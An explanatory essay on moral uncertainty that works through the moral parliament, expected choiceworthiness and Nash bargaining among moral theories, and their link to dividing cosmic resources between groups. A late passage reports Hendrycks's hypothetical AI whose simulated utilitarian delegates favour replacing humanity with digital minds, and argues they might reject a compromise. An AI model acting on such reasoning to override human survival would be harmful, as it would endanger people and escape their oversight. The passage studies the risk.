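# Moral parliaments and bargaining under moral uncertainty as models for compromise over the cosmic future

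## Moral uncertainty in one agent and value disagreement between agents

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain even if a person knew every other relevant fact. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows it would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal for herself or four insecticide-treated nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

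Philosophers who study moral uncertainty describe a morally uncertain person as having a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several moral theories, where a moral theory is any view that ranks options or outcomes as morally better or worse. They then ask what that person should do given those credences. One family of answers treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. This may be a moral parliament, an imagined assembly where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, or a formal bargaining problem of the kind economists study. A separate literature asks whether real groups with different values could divide cosmic resources, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use, so that each group gets most of what it wants. The two literatures share several authors and much of their mathematics, but it is less clear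 whether they address the same problem.

### Kira's dinner

A small example helps explain the standard proposals for a single agent. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare is a form of utilitarianism (the view that one should produce as much welfare as possible) that counts only human welfare. Vertebrate Welfare also counts the welfare of pigs and many other animals but treats that of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare includes clams as well. No Pork flatly prohibits eating pork but permits the other two dishes.

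| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Under the simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, Kira does whatever is permissible according to the theory she has most credence in. She eats the pork pie, even though she is 60 per cent sure that eating it is wrong.

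The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism. If the 90 per cent is divided equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has 9 per cent and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She must then do what egoism requires even where all ten varieties forbid it, although only the labelling of her views has changed. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule by counting two theories as one whenever the agent is certain that they will never give different verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, since almost any two variants disagree in some rare case, and so a real person's favourite theory will have a tiny credence. Their example is Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions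 of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. All 98 versions agree about the decision she faces, but the rule requires her to ignore them.

My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem. Kira adds up her credence in the theories that permit each dish and picks the dish most likely to be permissible. She picks the linguine, which has 50 per cent (30 from Vertebrate Welfare and 20 from No Pork), over the pie with 40 and the curry with 30.

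Like My Favourite Theory, this rule ignores how much is at stake. According to Human Welfare, a duller dinner is a trivial loss, whereas according to Animal Welfare, the linguine involves killing creatures that matter. The rule treats both choices as simply "wrong". MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Susan, who has equal credence in the view that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and the view that it has significant moral value. Her first option is fine if chimpanzees do not matter and extremely wrong if they do. Her second is extremely wrong if they do not matter and fine if they do. Her third is slightly wrong either way. Susan can be certain that the third option is wrong, so it can never be her favourite option, yet it still looks like the sensible choice. Any account of compromise has to allow for such options, since a compromise is very often something that nobody ranks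 first.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes the stakes into account directly. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, measured on that theory's own scale. Kira averages each dish's choiceworthiness across the four theories, weighting each theory by her credence in it, and chooses the dish with the highest average. Newberry and Ord do not give these choiceworthiness numbers, and say only that lentil curry is the plausible result.

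Some invented numbers show how the curry could win. Suppose each step down in Kira's enjoyment is a loss of 1, the harm to the clams is a loss of 20, and every dish is measured by how far it falls short of the best dish on each theory. The linguine falls short by 1 on Human Welfare and by 19 on Animal Welfare (20 for the clams, minus 1 because Kira enjoys it more than the curry), which averages to 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.3. The curry falls short by 2 on Human Welfare and by 1 on Vertebrate Welfare, which averages to 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The pie is far behind if the harm to the pig is given any serious weight. So the curry wins, although it is the dish least likely to be permissible and the one Kira would enjoy least.

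If the harm to the clams were less than 8 units on Animal Welfare, the linguine would win instead. The result also depends on a less obvious assumption, that a unit on Animal Welfare is worth the same as a unit on Human Welfare. Dividing every number on Animal Welfare by ten leaves that theory's own ranking unchanged but lowers the linguine's average shortfall to 0.59.

### Intertheoretic comparison

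MEC requires intertheoretic comparisons, which state how much a unit of value on one moral theory is worth in units of another. Three of Kira's theories are closely related, so one could set the exchange rate between them by assuming that her enjoyment of a meal counts the same on each. It is much harder to see how to set a rate for No Pork, because no amount of enjoyment can outweigh its absolute prohibition.

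MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC by analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. Moral truths may be necessary truths, they grant, but so are mathematical ones, and a person who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. They hold that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that where they are not there are principled ways to put theories on one scale. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think the analogy weaker than that. A gambler at a casino table can measure every outcome in dollars. Someone who hesitates between two moral theories has no such common currency, and they regard this as perhaps the most important difference between moral and factual uncertainty. They do not claim that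 it refutes MEC, only that it leaves room for rivals. (Critics also object that a theory with tiny credence can dictate choices under MEC if the stakes it posits are enormous, a problem known as fanaticism.)

A case about the long-run future in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates how much the exchange rate can matter. An agent has equal credence in three utilitarian views, which differ over whether there is a limit to how good or how bad a future can be. She can take a cautious gamble or an ambitious one. The cautious gamble has a 90 per cent chance of a happy and free civilisation of a hundred billion people, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious gamble has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

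If she compares the views by treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all of them, the ambitious gamble is far worse than extinction. If she instead equalises how widely each view's values spread around their average, the two gambles are close, with the cautious one slightly ahead. If she lines the views up pair by pair, according to what they seem to agree about, the ambitious gamble is much better than the cautious one. Her credences and each view's own ranking are the same in all three cases.

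### Many agents and one universe

Now suppose that several groups are each certain of their values, each controls some share of cosmic resources, and they disagree about how to use those resources. MacAskill estimates that 20 billion galaxies could be at stake.

The worry about this disagreement comes from a view that MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call "no easy eutopia", which holds that only a narrow range of futures is even mostly great. They define a mostly-great future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, counting extinction as zero, and a eutopia as one with at least 90 per cent. They argue that a civilisation could be rich, free and contented and still fall below half. People who expect most futures to be about equally good have little reason to worry about the disagreement.

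Part of the argument is a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors (such as how well people treat digital minds, whether they have the right account of wellbeing, and how they allocate space), each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is one half, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03, because one bad mistake is enough to lose most of the value. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the factors multiply. Someone who thinks that goods mostly add up will conclude that a wider range of futures comes close to the best one.

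*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the same two authors for the research organisation Forethought, examines who would aim at the target if it is narrow. They doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers. They are more hopeful that a minority, perhaps as few as one in a million people weighted by the power they hold, would come to have the right values and the motivation to act on them, and could get much of what they want by trading with everyone else.

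Compromise is easiest when most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. A reader who doubts that any moral view is objectively correct can replace "the correct moral view" with "the values I would hold after ideal reflection", as MacAskill suggests, and the question still applies.

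Such considerations raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from under 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. Forethought is much less hopeful about trade when every group wants unlimited resources, and warns that threats between groups could destroy most of the value that trade creates.

### A bargain in numbers

Bargaining theory provides terms for describing both problems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a two-party example whose numbers also fit a case from Forethought. In the Forethought case, one group cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom. For each group, twice the resources, well used, are twice as good. Each group's prospects are scored from 0 (nothing it values) to 1 (everything devoted to what it values), with the bliss group's score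 listed first. If all resources go to bliss, the scores are (1, 0). If all go to wisdom, they are (0, 1). A hybrid, a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, scores (0.7, 0.7).

The feasible set is every outcome the parties could bring about together, which here means these three outcomes and any lottery over them. The disagreement point is the outcome assumed to follow if they reach no deal. Suppose each group would then take half the resources and use them separately, for scores of (0.5, 0.5). A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for at least one party and worse for none. Moving from the even split to the hybrid is a Pareto improvement, since both groups go from 0.5 to 0.7, but moving from the even split to all-bliss is not. Once the groups have the hybrid, no further Pareto improvement is possible, because any gain for one is a loss for the other.

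The prospects for compromise depend on the disagreement point. If the bliss group could win a damaging conflict, so that the payoffs without a deal were (0.8, 0.05), it would refuse the hybrid. Both groups would still accept some other deals, such as a lottery between the hybrid and all-bliss, but any deal that gives the bliss group at least 0.8 gives the wisdom group at most about 0.47.

A party's bargaining weight sets its influence on the deal, and the two weights sum to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take (0, 0) as the disagreement point and apply the Nash bargaining solution, the standard rule for selecting a deal. This rule selects the hybrid when the bliss party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, and gives roughly (0.9, 0.23) when it is 0.9. Maximising the weighted average of these scores, as MEC would if the two scales were comparable, also selects the hybrid between 0.3 and 0.7, but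 gives the bliss party everything at 0.9.

### The proposed correspondence

The parties in that arithmetic need not be people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe moral uncertainty as a conflict between internal parts of an agent, where only the agent as a whole can act. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the link to trade between people explicit. In their example, Jane has savings to give away and equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. The first theory implies that she should fund a fertility programme, and the second that she should fund contraception. If she divides the money equally, the two programmes cancel out. Neither theory ranks malaria nets first, but both rank them above that result, so giving everything to the nets is a Pareto improvement for the two theories, even though only one person is involved. Toby Ord reached the same conclusion about separate people with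 opposed moral views and called their exchange moral trade.

There are reasons to doubt that the match is exact. When groups fail to agree, one can try to predict what they will do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so the theorist has to choose a disagreement point. This could be the worst available result for each theory, or a lottery that gives each theory's top option a chance equal to the credence in that theory. The purpose may also differ. Kira wants to act well given her best guesses about what is right, and Forethought points out that a procedure designed to give everyone what they want can produce very different outcomes from one designed to pool everyone's best guesses. The pairings below are therefore a hypothesis to be tested.

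| Element | One uncertain agent | Many agents who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Moral theory | Group with shared values |
| Bargaining weight | Credence | Power or resources |
| What the deal settles | The agent's choice | The use of cosmic resources |
| Feasible set | Options open to the agent | Possible divisions and joint uses of resources |
| Disagreement point | Chosen by the theorist | What the groups would do without a deal |

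## The moral parliament: delegates, negotiation and voting

The moral parliament is the best-known proposal for handling one person's moral uncertainty through bargaining among moral theories. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He described it briefly in a January 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, and Newberry and Ord first stated it formally in their 2021 report.

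Bostrom began with the problem that a morally uncertain person cannot simply apply expected utility theory, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility. Even closely related theories can be hard to combine. In his example, someone torn between total and average utilitarianism must decide whether to perform an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than average, could have this effect.

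Bostrom proposed letting delegates for each theory bargain and vote. Someone with 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and otherwise live selfishly. The egoist delegates get their way on most things but yield to the utilitarians on the issue the utilitarians care about most. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and said it was under-determined.

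### How the parliament decides

Newberry and Ord take the agent's options and credences as given, just as MEC does. In the simplest version, the parliament has 100 delegates, and each moral theory gets one delegate for every percentage point of credence the agent has in it. The delegates then negotiate. They can trade votes on different motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Finally, each delegate votes for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

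Delegates vote as individuals, so the parliament avoids the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory. It also does not require comparing choiceworthiness across theories, since credence alone determines the number of delegates.

Some invented numbers show what the voting rule does to the negotiation. Each theory scores three options on its own scale.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
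| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Suppose Theory 1 has 70 delegates and Theory 2 has 30. If the option with the most votes wins, Theory 1's delegates can pass A and have no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, they face a 30 per cent chance of B if all delegates vote for their favourite option. The expected scores are then 7.3 for Theory 1 and 3.7 for Theory 2. If all of Theory 2's delegates and 30 of Theory 1's switch to C, A gets 40 votes and C gets 60, and the expected scores rise to 7.6 and 4.0.

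Even a delegation of five has some bargaining power, because its votes carry a 5 per cent chance of an outcome the majority dislikes. The concessions it can win are limited, though, because Theory 1's 95 delegates expect 9.55 without a deal and so will give up at most 0.45 of a point to get one.

Newberry and Ord distinguish their rule from Random Dictator, in which a lottery picks one voter who then decides. For a given set of votes, both rules give each option the same chance of winning, but Newberry and Ord's delegates bargain before the draw, so the winning vote may well be for a compromise.

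But the deal has to be binding. Once the delegates have agreed on 40 votes for A and 60 for C, any one of Theory 1's delegates can raise that theory's expected score by 0.04 by switching from C back to A. Theory 2's delegates have the same incentive to switch back to B. If they all switch, the vote returns to 70 for A and 30 for B, and both theories are worse off than under the deal.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, study the same difficulty among real voters. They imagine three factions, each with a favourite option that the others dislike, and a fourth option that two of the factions like almost as much as their favourites. If one faction has a majority and everyone votes strategically, the fourth option has no chance of winning under nearly every existing method. Either the majority's favourite wins for certain,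 or each favourite gets a chance proportional to its faction's size.

Their remedy is to build the commitment into the ballot. Under one of their two methods, a voter who rates an option at 13 promises to approve it if fewer than 13 per cent of voters withhold approval. After working out which promises take effect, the method draws one ballot at random and, from the options approved on it, elects the one with the most approvals overall. An option that everyone rates above zero is certain to win. If only two of three factions can accept an option, it wins with a probability equal to their combined share of the voters, and otherwise the third faction's favourite wins.

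Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for their worst option to 100 for their best. Average satisfaction was about 61 under their methods, 57 under a plain random ballot and 67 under most majority methods. So commitments recover part of the satisfaction lost under proportional lotteries, but protecting minorities still lowers the average.

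### The lottery that never takes place

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate opposed. Bostrom's post therefore included what he called an extra trick, which Newberry and Ord keep. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a proportional lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice this, but Newberry and Ord reply that the delegates are imaginary, so the theorist can stipulate that they do not know.

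It is coherent to calculate what the delegates would agree to under a lottery, count the resulting votes and choose the option with the most. It is harder to say why the delegates should regard the result as a fair bargain. At 70 delegates to 30, the deal above puts C ahead, so Theory 1 gets 6, although its delegates expected 7.6 from the deal and could have imposed A for a score of 10. At 80 to 20, the expected scores without a deal are 8.2 and 2.8, and the delegates might settle on 60 votes for A and 40 for C, for expected scores of 8.4 and 3.0. But A then wins outright, so Theory 2 gets 1, the same as without negotiation, and its delegates have given up their votes for B in return for a chance of C that did not exist.

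Bostrom imagined a lottery to remove the artificial 50 per cent threshold that gives a majority absolute power. In this example, imagining a lottery only moves the threshold. If the delegates always reach a Pareto-efficient deal, C wins whenever the larger theory has less than about 72 per cent of the delegates, and A wins whenever that theory has more than about 78 per cent.

The old threshold still applies in full when no compromise is available. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion that tried to formalise Bostrom's sketch, describes a single choice between two options. One theory holds that the first option is vastly worse than the second, while a slightly more probable theory holds that it is a tiny bit better. There is nothing to trade, so the first option wins, whereas a real lottery would have given the second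 nearly an even chance.

Bargains between people usually have authority partly because the people gave informed consent, but these delegates consent under a false belief about how much their votes count. This matters little to someone who only wants a procedure that gives sensible answers. Someone who likes the parliament because it treats theories fairly has a reason to accept the real lottery, including its occasional bad results, or to look for a bargaining rule that doesn't require deception.

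### Compromise options

Newberry and Ord's main argument for a parliament is that it captures intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. They imagine two theories and two options, where each theory rates a different option highly and finds the other "barely conscionable". A third option that both theories found fairly good would seem more appropriate than either of those options, as in Susan's case.

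MEC usually does not select that third option. On a graph with one theory's choiceworthiness on each axis, options that MEC counts as equally good lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the agent's credences and on the exchange rate between the theories. MEC chooses the first option this line touches as it slides in from the top right. For most slopes, that is one of the extreme options.

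In the example above, suppose that credence and exchange rate together give Theory 1 a weight of *w* and Theory 2 a weight of 1 − *w*. MEC then gives A a value of 1 + 9*w*, B a value of 10 − 9*w* and C a value of 6, so C wins only if *w* is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Negotiation followed by the plurality count picks C over a wider range of credences, from roughly a quarter to three quarters, so the argument succeeds in this case.

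MEC is less successful when the compromise is a little worse. If C is replaced with an option D that scores 5 on both theories, MEC never picks D, because either A or B is worth at least 5.5 whatever the value of *w*. Newberry and Ord point out that some versions of the parliament could pick D, which would show that those versions are formally distinct from every version of MEC. Proportional chances voting alone does not lead the parliament to choose D. If the delegates fail to agree, the two sides' expected scores from the lottery add up to 11 whatever the credences, whereas their scores from D add up to 10. At least one side therefore prefers the lottery to D, unless its delegates dislike risk or expect a breakdown in talks to lead to something worse than a lottery.

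A defender of MEC can also question the intuition. If A is barely conscionable under Theory 2, a score of 1 out of 10 may be far too generous. If each theory instead gave the other's favourite −50, MEC would pick D for every *w* between about 0.08 and 0.92. Readers who feel strongly that neither extreme will do may be imagining numbers like these, in which case their intuition is consistent with MEC.

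To study what ordinary people call a compromise, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants in the United States which of three health policies was the best compromise for the three groups affected. In one example with groups of equal size, the first policy cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others. The second cuts it by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and the third by $51 for everyone. The second policy has the largest total savings, while the third has the largest product of the three groups' savings, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises.

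Where the two criteria favoured different outcomes, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When the researchers added charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product. This fits Newberry and Ord's claim about intuitions, although they do not argue for the product. But Moore and colleagues asked about groups of people, where an unequal result may seem unfair. A moral theory has no welfare, so it isn't obvious that the same concern for equality should apply to theories. The researchers also asked for a compromise, which an agent trying to act rightly may not be looking for.

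### Cycles and the problem of ideal government

Because a parliament votes, it inherits the problems of voting. The most serious one that Newberry and Ord discuss is a version of the Condorcet paradox. An agent divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank three options as follows.

| Option | Theory 1 (1/3) | Theory 2 (1/3) | Theory 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Worst | Second |
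| Y | Second | Best | Worst |
| Z | Worst | Second | Best |

When only two options are available, two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so the parliament's verdicts form a cycle. Negotiation doesn't help, because a vote on two options leaves nothing to trade. An agent who follows these verdicts one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series she could have chosen. My Favourite Option can also produce such a cycle, but MEC cannot as long as each option keeps the same score from one choice to the next.

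Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major theoretical defect, but they think it is nearly unavoidable if the parliament is to avoid fanaticism. They note that the defect shrinks as the parliament settles more decisions together, though the negotiation then becomes too complex to work through.

Newberry and Ord also raise the objection that political theory offers no settled model of a parliament, whereas MEC can draw on expected utility theory. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important flaw. Specifying the moral parliament fully might therefore require solving the problem of ideal government. Newberry and Ord see this as a challenge to overcome rather than a reason to reject the proposal.

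The proposal has large gaps. In a comment reproduced in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion, Bostrom said that he and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified what that meant, and that they had no rule for setting the agenda. Proportional chances voting makes blackmail a more serious problem. Under majority rule, the other delegates can ignore a lone delegate with 1 per cent of the vote who threatens to vote for something monstrous, but under a proportional lottery the threat carries a 1 per cent chance of that outcome, and they may make concessions to avoid it. Newberry and Ord appeal to common sense about which options belong in a motion. That is probably enough for choosing a dinner, but less so when adding or dropping an option would change which deals are possible.

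Leaving these matters to the delegates would not help, since they would need a voting rule to choose a voting rule. They might also disagree about the rule for moral reasons. For example, an egalitarian delegate might want strong protection for minorities, while a utilitarian might want the rule that produces the highest total welfare.

### Other rules as parliaments, and the Moral Parliament Tool

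The same looseness lets Newberry and Ord describe the rival theories of moral uncertainty as parliaments. My Favourite Theory is a parliament where the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, with no deals or tactical voting. MEC is range voting, in which each delegate honestly scores every option and the highest total wins. Different ways of comparing theories become different scoring rules, such as requiring every delegate to give the worst option 0 and the best 1.

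Newberry and Ord acknowledge the worry that a framework able to describe every rival may add little of substance. Redescribing the three rivals does reveal one difference, which is that none of them involves deals. Much of what distinguishes the moral parliament must therefore come from negotiation, the part that Newberry and Ord specify least.

The Moral Parliament Tool, a web application from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets users test how much the choice of rule matters in practice. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews and asks how it would divide a charitable budget among up to 19 hypothetical projects. A worldview is a set of numerical weights for the importance of things such as different animals, future people, pleasure, justice and risk. Each project has a profile of who benefits and how, and a scale, which is how much good it would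 do if it succeeded and all its effects were fully valued. The tool uses these to score each project on each worldview, and the chosen rule turns the scores into a decision. The rules include approval, ranked-choice and Borda voting (which awards points by rank), MEC, My Favourite Theory, a rule that favours the worst-off worldview, and two bargaining rules.

To test the tool, the team modelled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Using a 2019 survey of the community, they gave about two thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism. They offered this parliament three projects each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

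| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects to prevent global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace, Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of the budget as it likes, and Nash bargaining also lets the worldviews strike deals. Ranked-choice voting always funds a single project, because delegates vote on projects rather than on ways to divide the money. The other rules spread the money across projects partly because the team assume that each project does less good per dollar as it receives more, but they report the same general pattern without that assumption.

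Changing the assumptions about a project can matter as much as changing the decision rule. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, a fund that raises public awareness of existential threats did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team increased the fund's scale tenfold, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

These are illustrations, and the team chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. They also warn that numerical scores may not suit deontologists, who think in terms of what is permitted. The tool does not test Newberry and Ord's preferred procedure, free negotiation followed by proportional chances voting, because the listed rules do not include it. It still makes the objection about ideal government harder to set aside, because it shows that the missing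 details matter. Depending on the rule, a donor with fixed credences could end up funding one project or nearly all of them.

### Parliaments run by AI, and parliaments without moral truth

Several researchers have proposed that an AI system could run such a parliament to guide its own behaviour. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks imagines a powerful system that simulates delegates for utilitarianism (40 per cent), Kantianism (30 per cent) and virtue ethics (30 per cent). The utilitarians want to replace humanity with digital minds that produce more happiness. The Kantians insist that nobody kill the humans but do not mind how well they live. The two sides agree to keep the humans and make their lives as good as possible. Hendrycks says this would make catastrophe less likely without guaranteeing a good outcome. It is doubtful that the utilitarians would accept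 the deal, because if they think replacement would create a thousand times as much happiness, then under proportional chances voting they should prefer a 40 per cent chance of it to any deal that rules it out.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) presents a small working version, tested on simulated trolley problems in which an agent can save some people by harming others. Each moral theory received an equal budget of votes to use over a series of actions, and learned to vote for the outcomes it preferred. The program weighted the votes by credence. Because the theories could not make deals, an option that was no theory's favourite could fail to win even when it seemed the best compromise, since a theory with a slight preference for something else would put its whole budget there. The system could also fail to give a theory more influence when more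 was at stake for it. Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative takes the votes directly from each theory's actual preferences, rescaled so that they vary equally widely. This allows compromises again, but it is in effect MEC with a particular exchange rate.

A parliament may also suit people who think there is no moral truth to be uncertain about. Such a person could hear every argument, learn every relevant fact and still be drawn to several moral outlooks. The number of delegates for each outlook would then represent how strongly it appeals to her, rather than her credence in it. This makes her parliament more like an assembly of people who want different things. It also removes the objection that a compromise between theories might miss the true one.

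## Bargaining and market models among moral theories

In Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, delegates negotiate before they vote, but the model doesn't specify which deal they will reach. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for human bargainers that selects one agreement based on what each party wants and what each would get without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and apply a version of Nash's rule directly to moral theories. Later philosophers kept the bargaining but gave each theory its own share of the agent's money, so the theories resemble traders more than delegates.

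### The Nash rule for theories

With two theories, the agent chooses the option *a* that maximises this product:

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to the first theory, on that theory's own scale. The score the first theory gives to the disagreement point is d₁, and the agent's credence in the theory is p₁. The second bracket does the same for the second theory, and each further theory adds a bracket. Each bracket measures how much a theory gains over the disagreement point, and its exponent determines how much that gain counts. The rule considers only options that leave every theory at least as well off as the disagreement point. These include lotteries, such as a 30 per cent chance of one act and a 70 per cent chance of another.

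The Nash rule requires no intertheoretic comparison. Multiplying every score on the second theory by 100 makes each gain on that theory 100 times larger. The product for every option then grows by the same factor, 100^p₂, so the same option still wins. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores also changes nothing, because the constant is added to d too and cancels out. MEC adds scores instead of multiplying gains, so rescaling one theory could change Kira's dinner under MEC.

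The rule also avoids My Favourite Theory's counting problem. If an agent splits a theory with credence 0.4 into two identical copies with credences 0.1 and 0.3, the theory's gain x enters the product as x^0.1 × x^0.3. This equals x^0.4, so the split has no effect.

The model assumes that every theory ranks gambles by their expected value. This excludes theories whose rankings run in cycles and theories that judge a gamble by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the restriction awkward, since a person may have some credence in such theories, but they point out that MEC has the same limitation.

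### Nash's axioms

The case for multiplying gains rests largely on a theorem by Nash, who listed four conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. Kaczmarek and colleagues state the conditions as follows.

- **Scale invariance:** rescaling a party's scores does not change the deal.
- **Pareto optimality:** no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
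- **Symmetry:** parties with the same scores and the same disagreement payoff do equally well.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal.

The rule that meets all four conditions has no exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need exponents to reflect different credences in the moral theories, so they drop the symmetry condition and use the asymmetric Nash solution.

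The fourth condition is the most disputed. Some game theorists object that a party's best available outcome sets its level of aspiration, so removing that outcome could reasonably change the bargain even if nobody expected to get it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a weaker condition is harder to deny: an option that is worse than another according to every theory should make no difference to the bargain. They illustrate this with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism.

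| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but the application for them can still change which project gets the money. Suppose that Abdullah's credences are equal and that he sets the disagreement point at the worst available score on each theory. Without the rat application, that point is (10, 0), and eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9. With the rat application, the point drops to (−50, 0), and cash transfers win because their gains of 60 and 10 multiply to 600, while eradication's gains of 65 and 9 multiply to 585.

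Nash's fourth condition does not prevent this, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fix the problem by taking the worst scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, where no theory can do better without another doing worse. A version of MEC that makes theories comparable by equalising the distance between their best and worst options has the same fault. It also switches from eradication to cash transfers when the rat application arrives, and the same remedy works. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two approaches roughly equal on this point.

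### Why the middle option wins

The earlier example with bliss and wisdom had three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The middle option won for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

At equal credences, the product for the middle option is 0.7. Each extreme option scores zero because one theory gains nothing from it, and an even lottery between the extremes scores 0.5. If a small chance of the first option is mixed into the middle one, the second theory loses 0.07 for every 0.03 that the first gains. Both start from 0.7, so the product rises only if 3 × p₁ is greater than 7 × p₂, which requires the first theory's credence to be above 0.7. By the same reasoning, mixing in the other extreme option raises the product only if the first theory's credence is below 0.3.

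When credence in the first theory exceeds 0.7, the deal is a lottery between the middle option and the first theory's favourite. The first theory's score then equals its credence, and the second theory's score is seven thirds of its own credence. The second theory's score therefore falls steadily and reaches zero only when its credence does, whereas under MEC it drops to zero suddenly.

If the middle option is removed and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0), the rule selects a lottery between the two extremes that gives each theory's favourite a chance equal to the credence in that theory. The result is the same as that of the proportional lottery in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

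### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The Nash rule therefore maximises p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂), which is the expected logarithm of the gain, with the expectation taken over moral theories. The logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so a theory's first unit of gain counts for more than its tenth. An agent who follows the rule is therefore averse to moral risk, meaning that she will accept a lower average score across theories to avoid doing very badly on any one of them.

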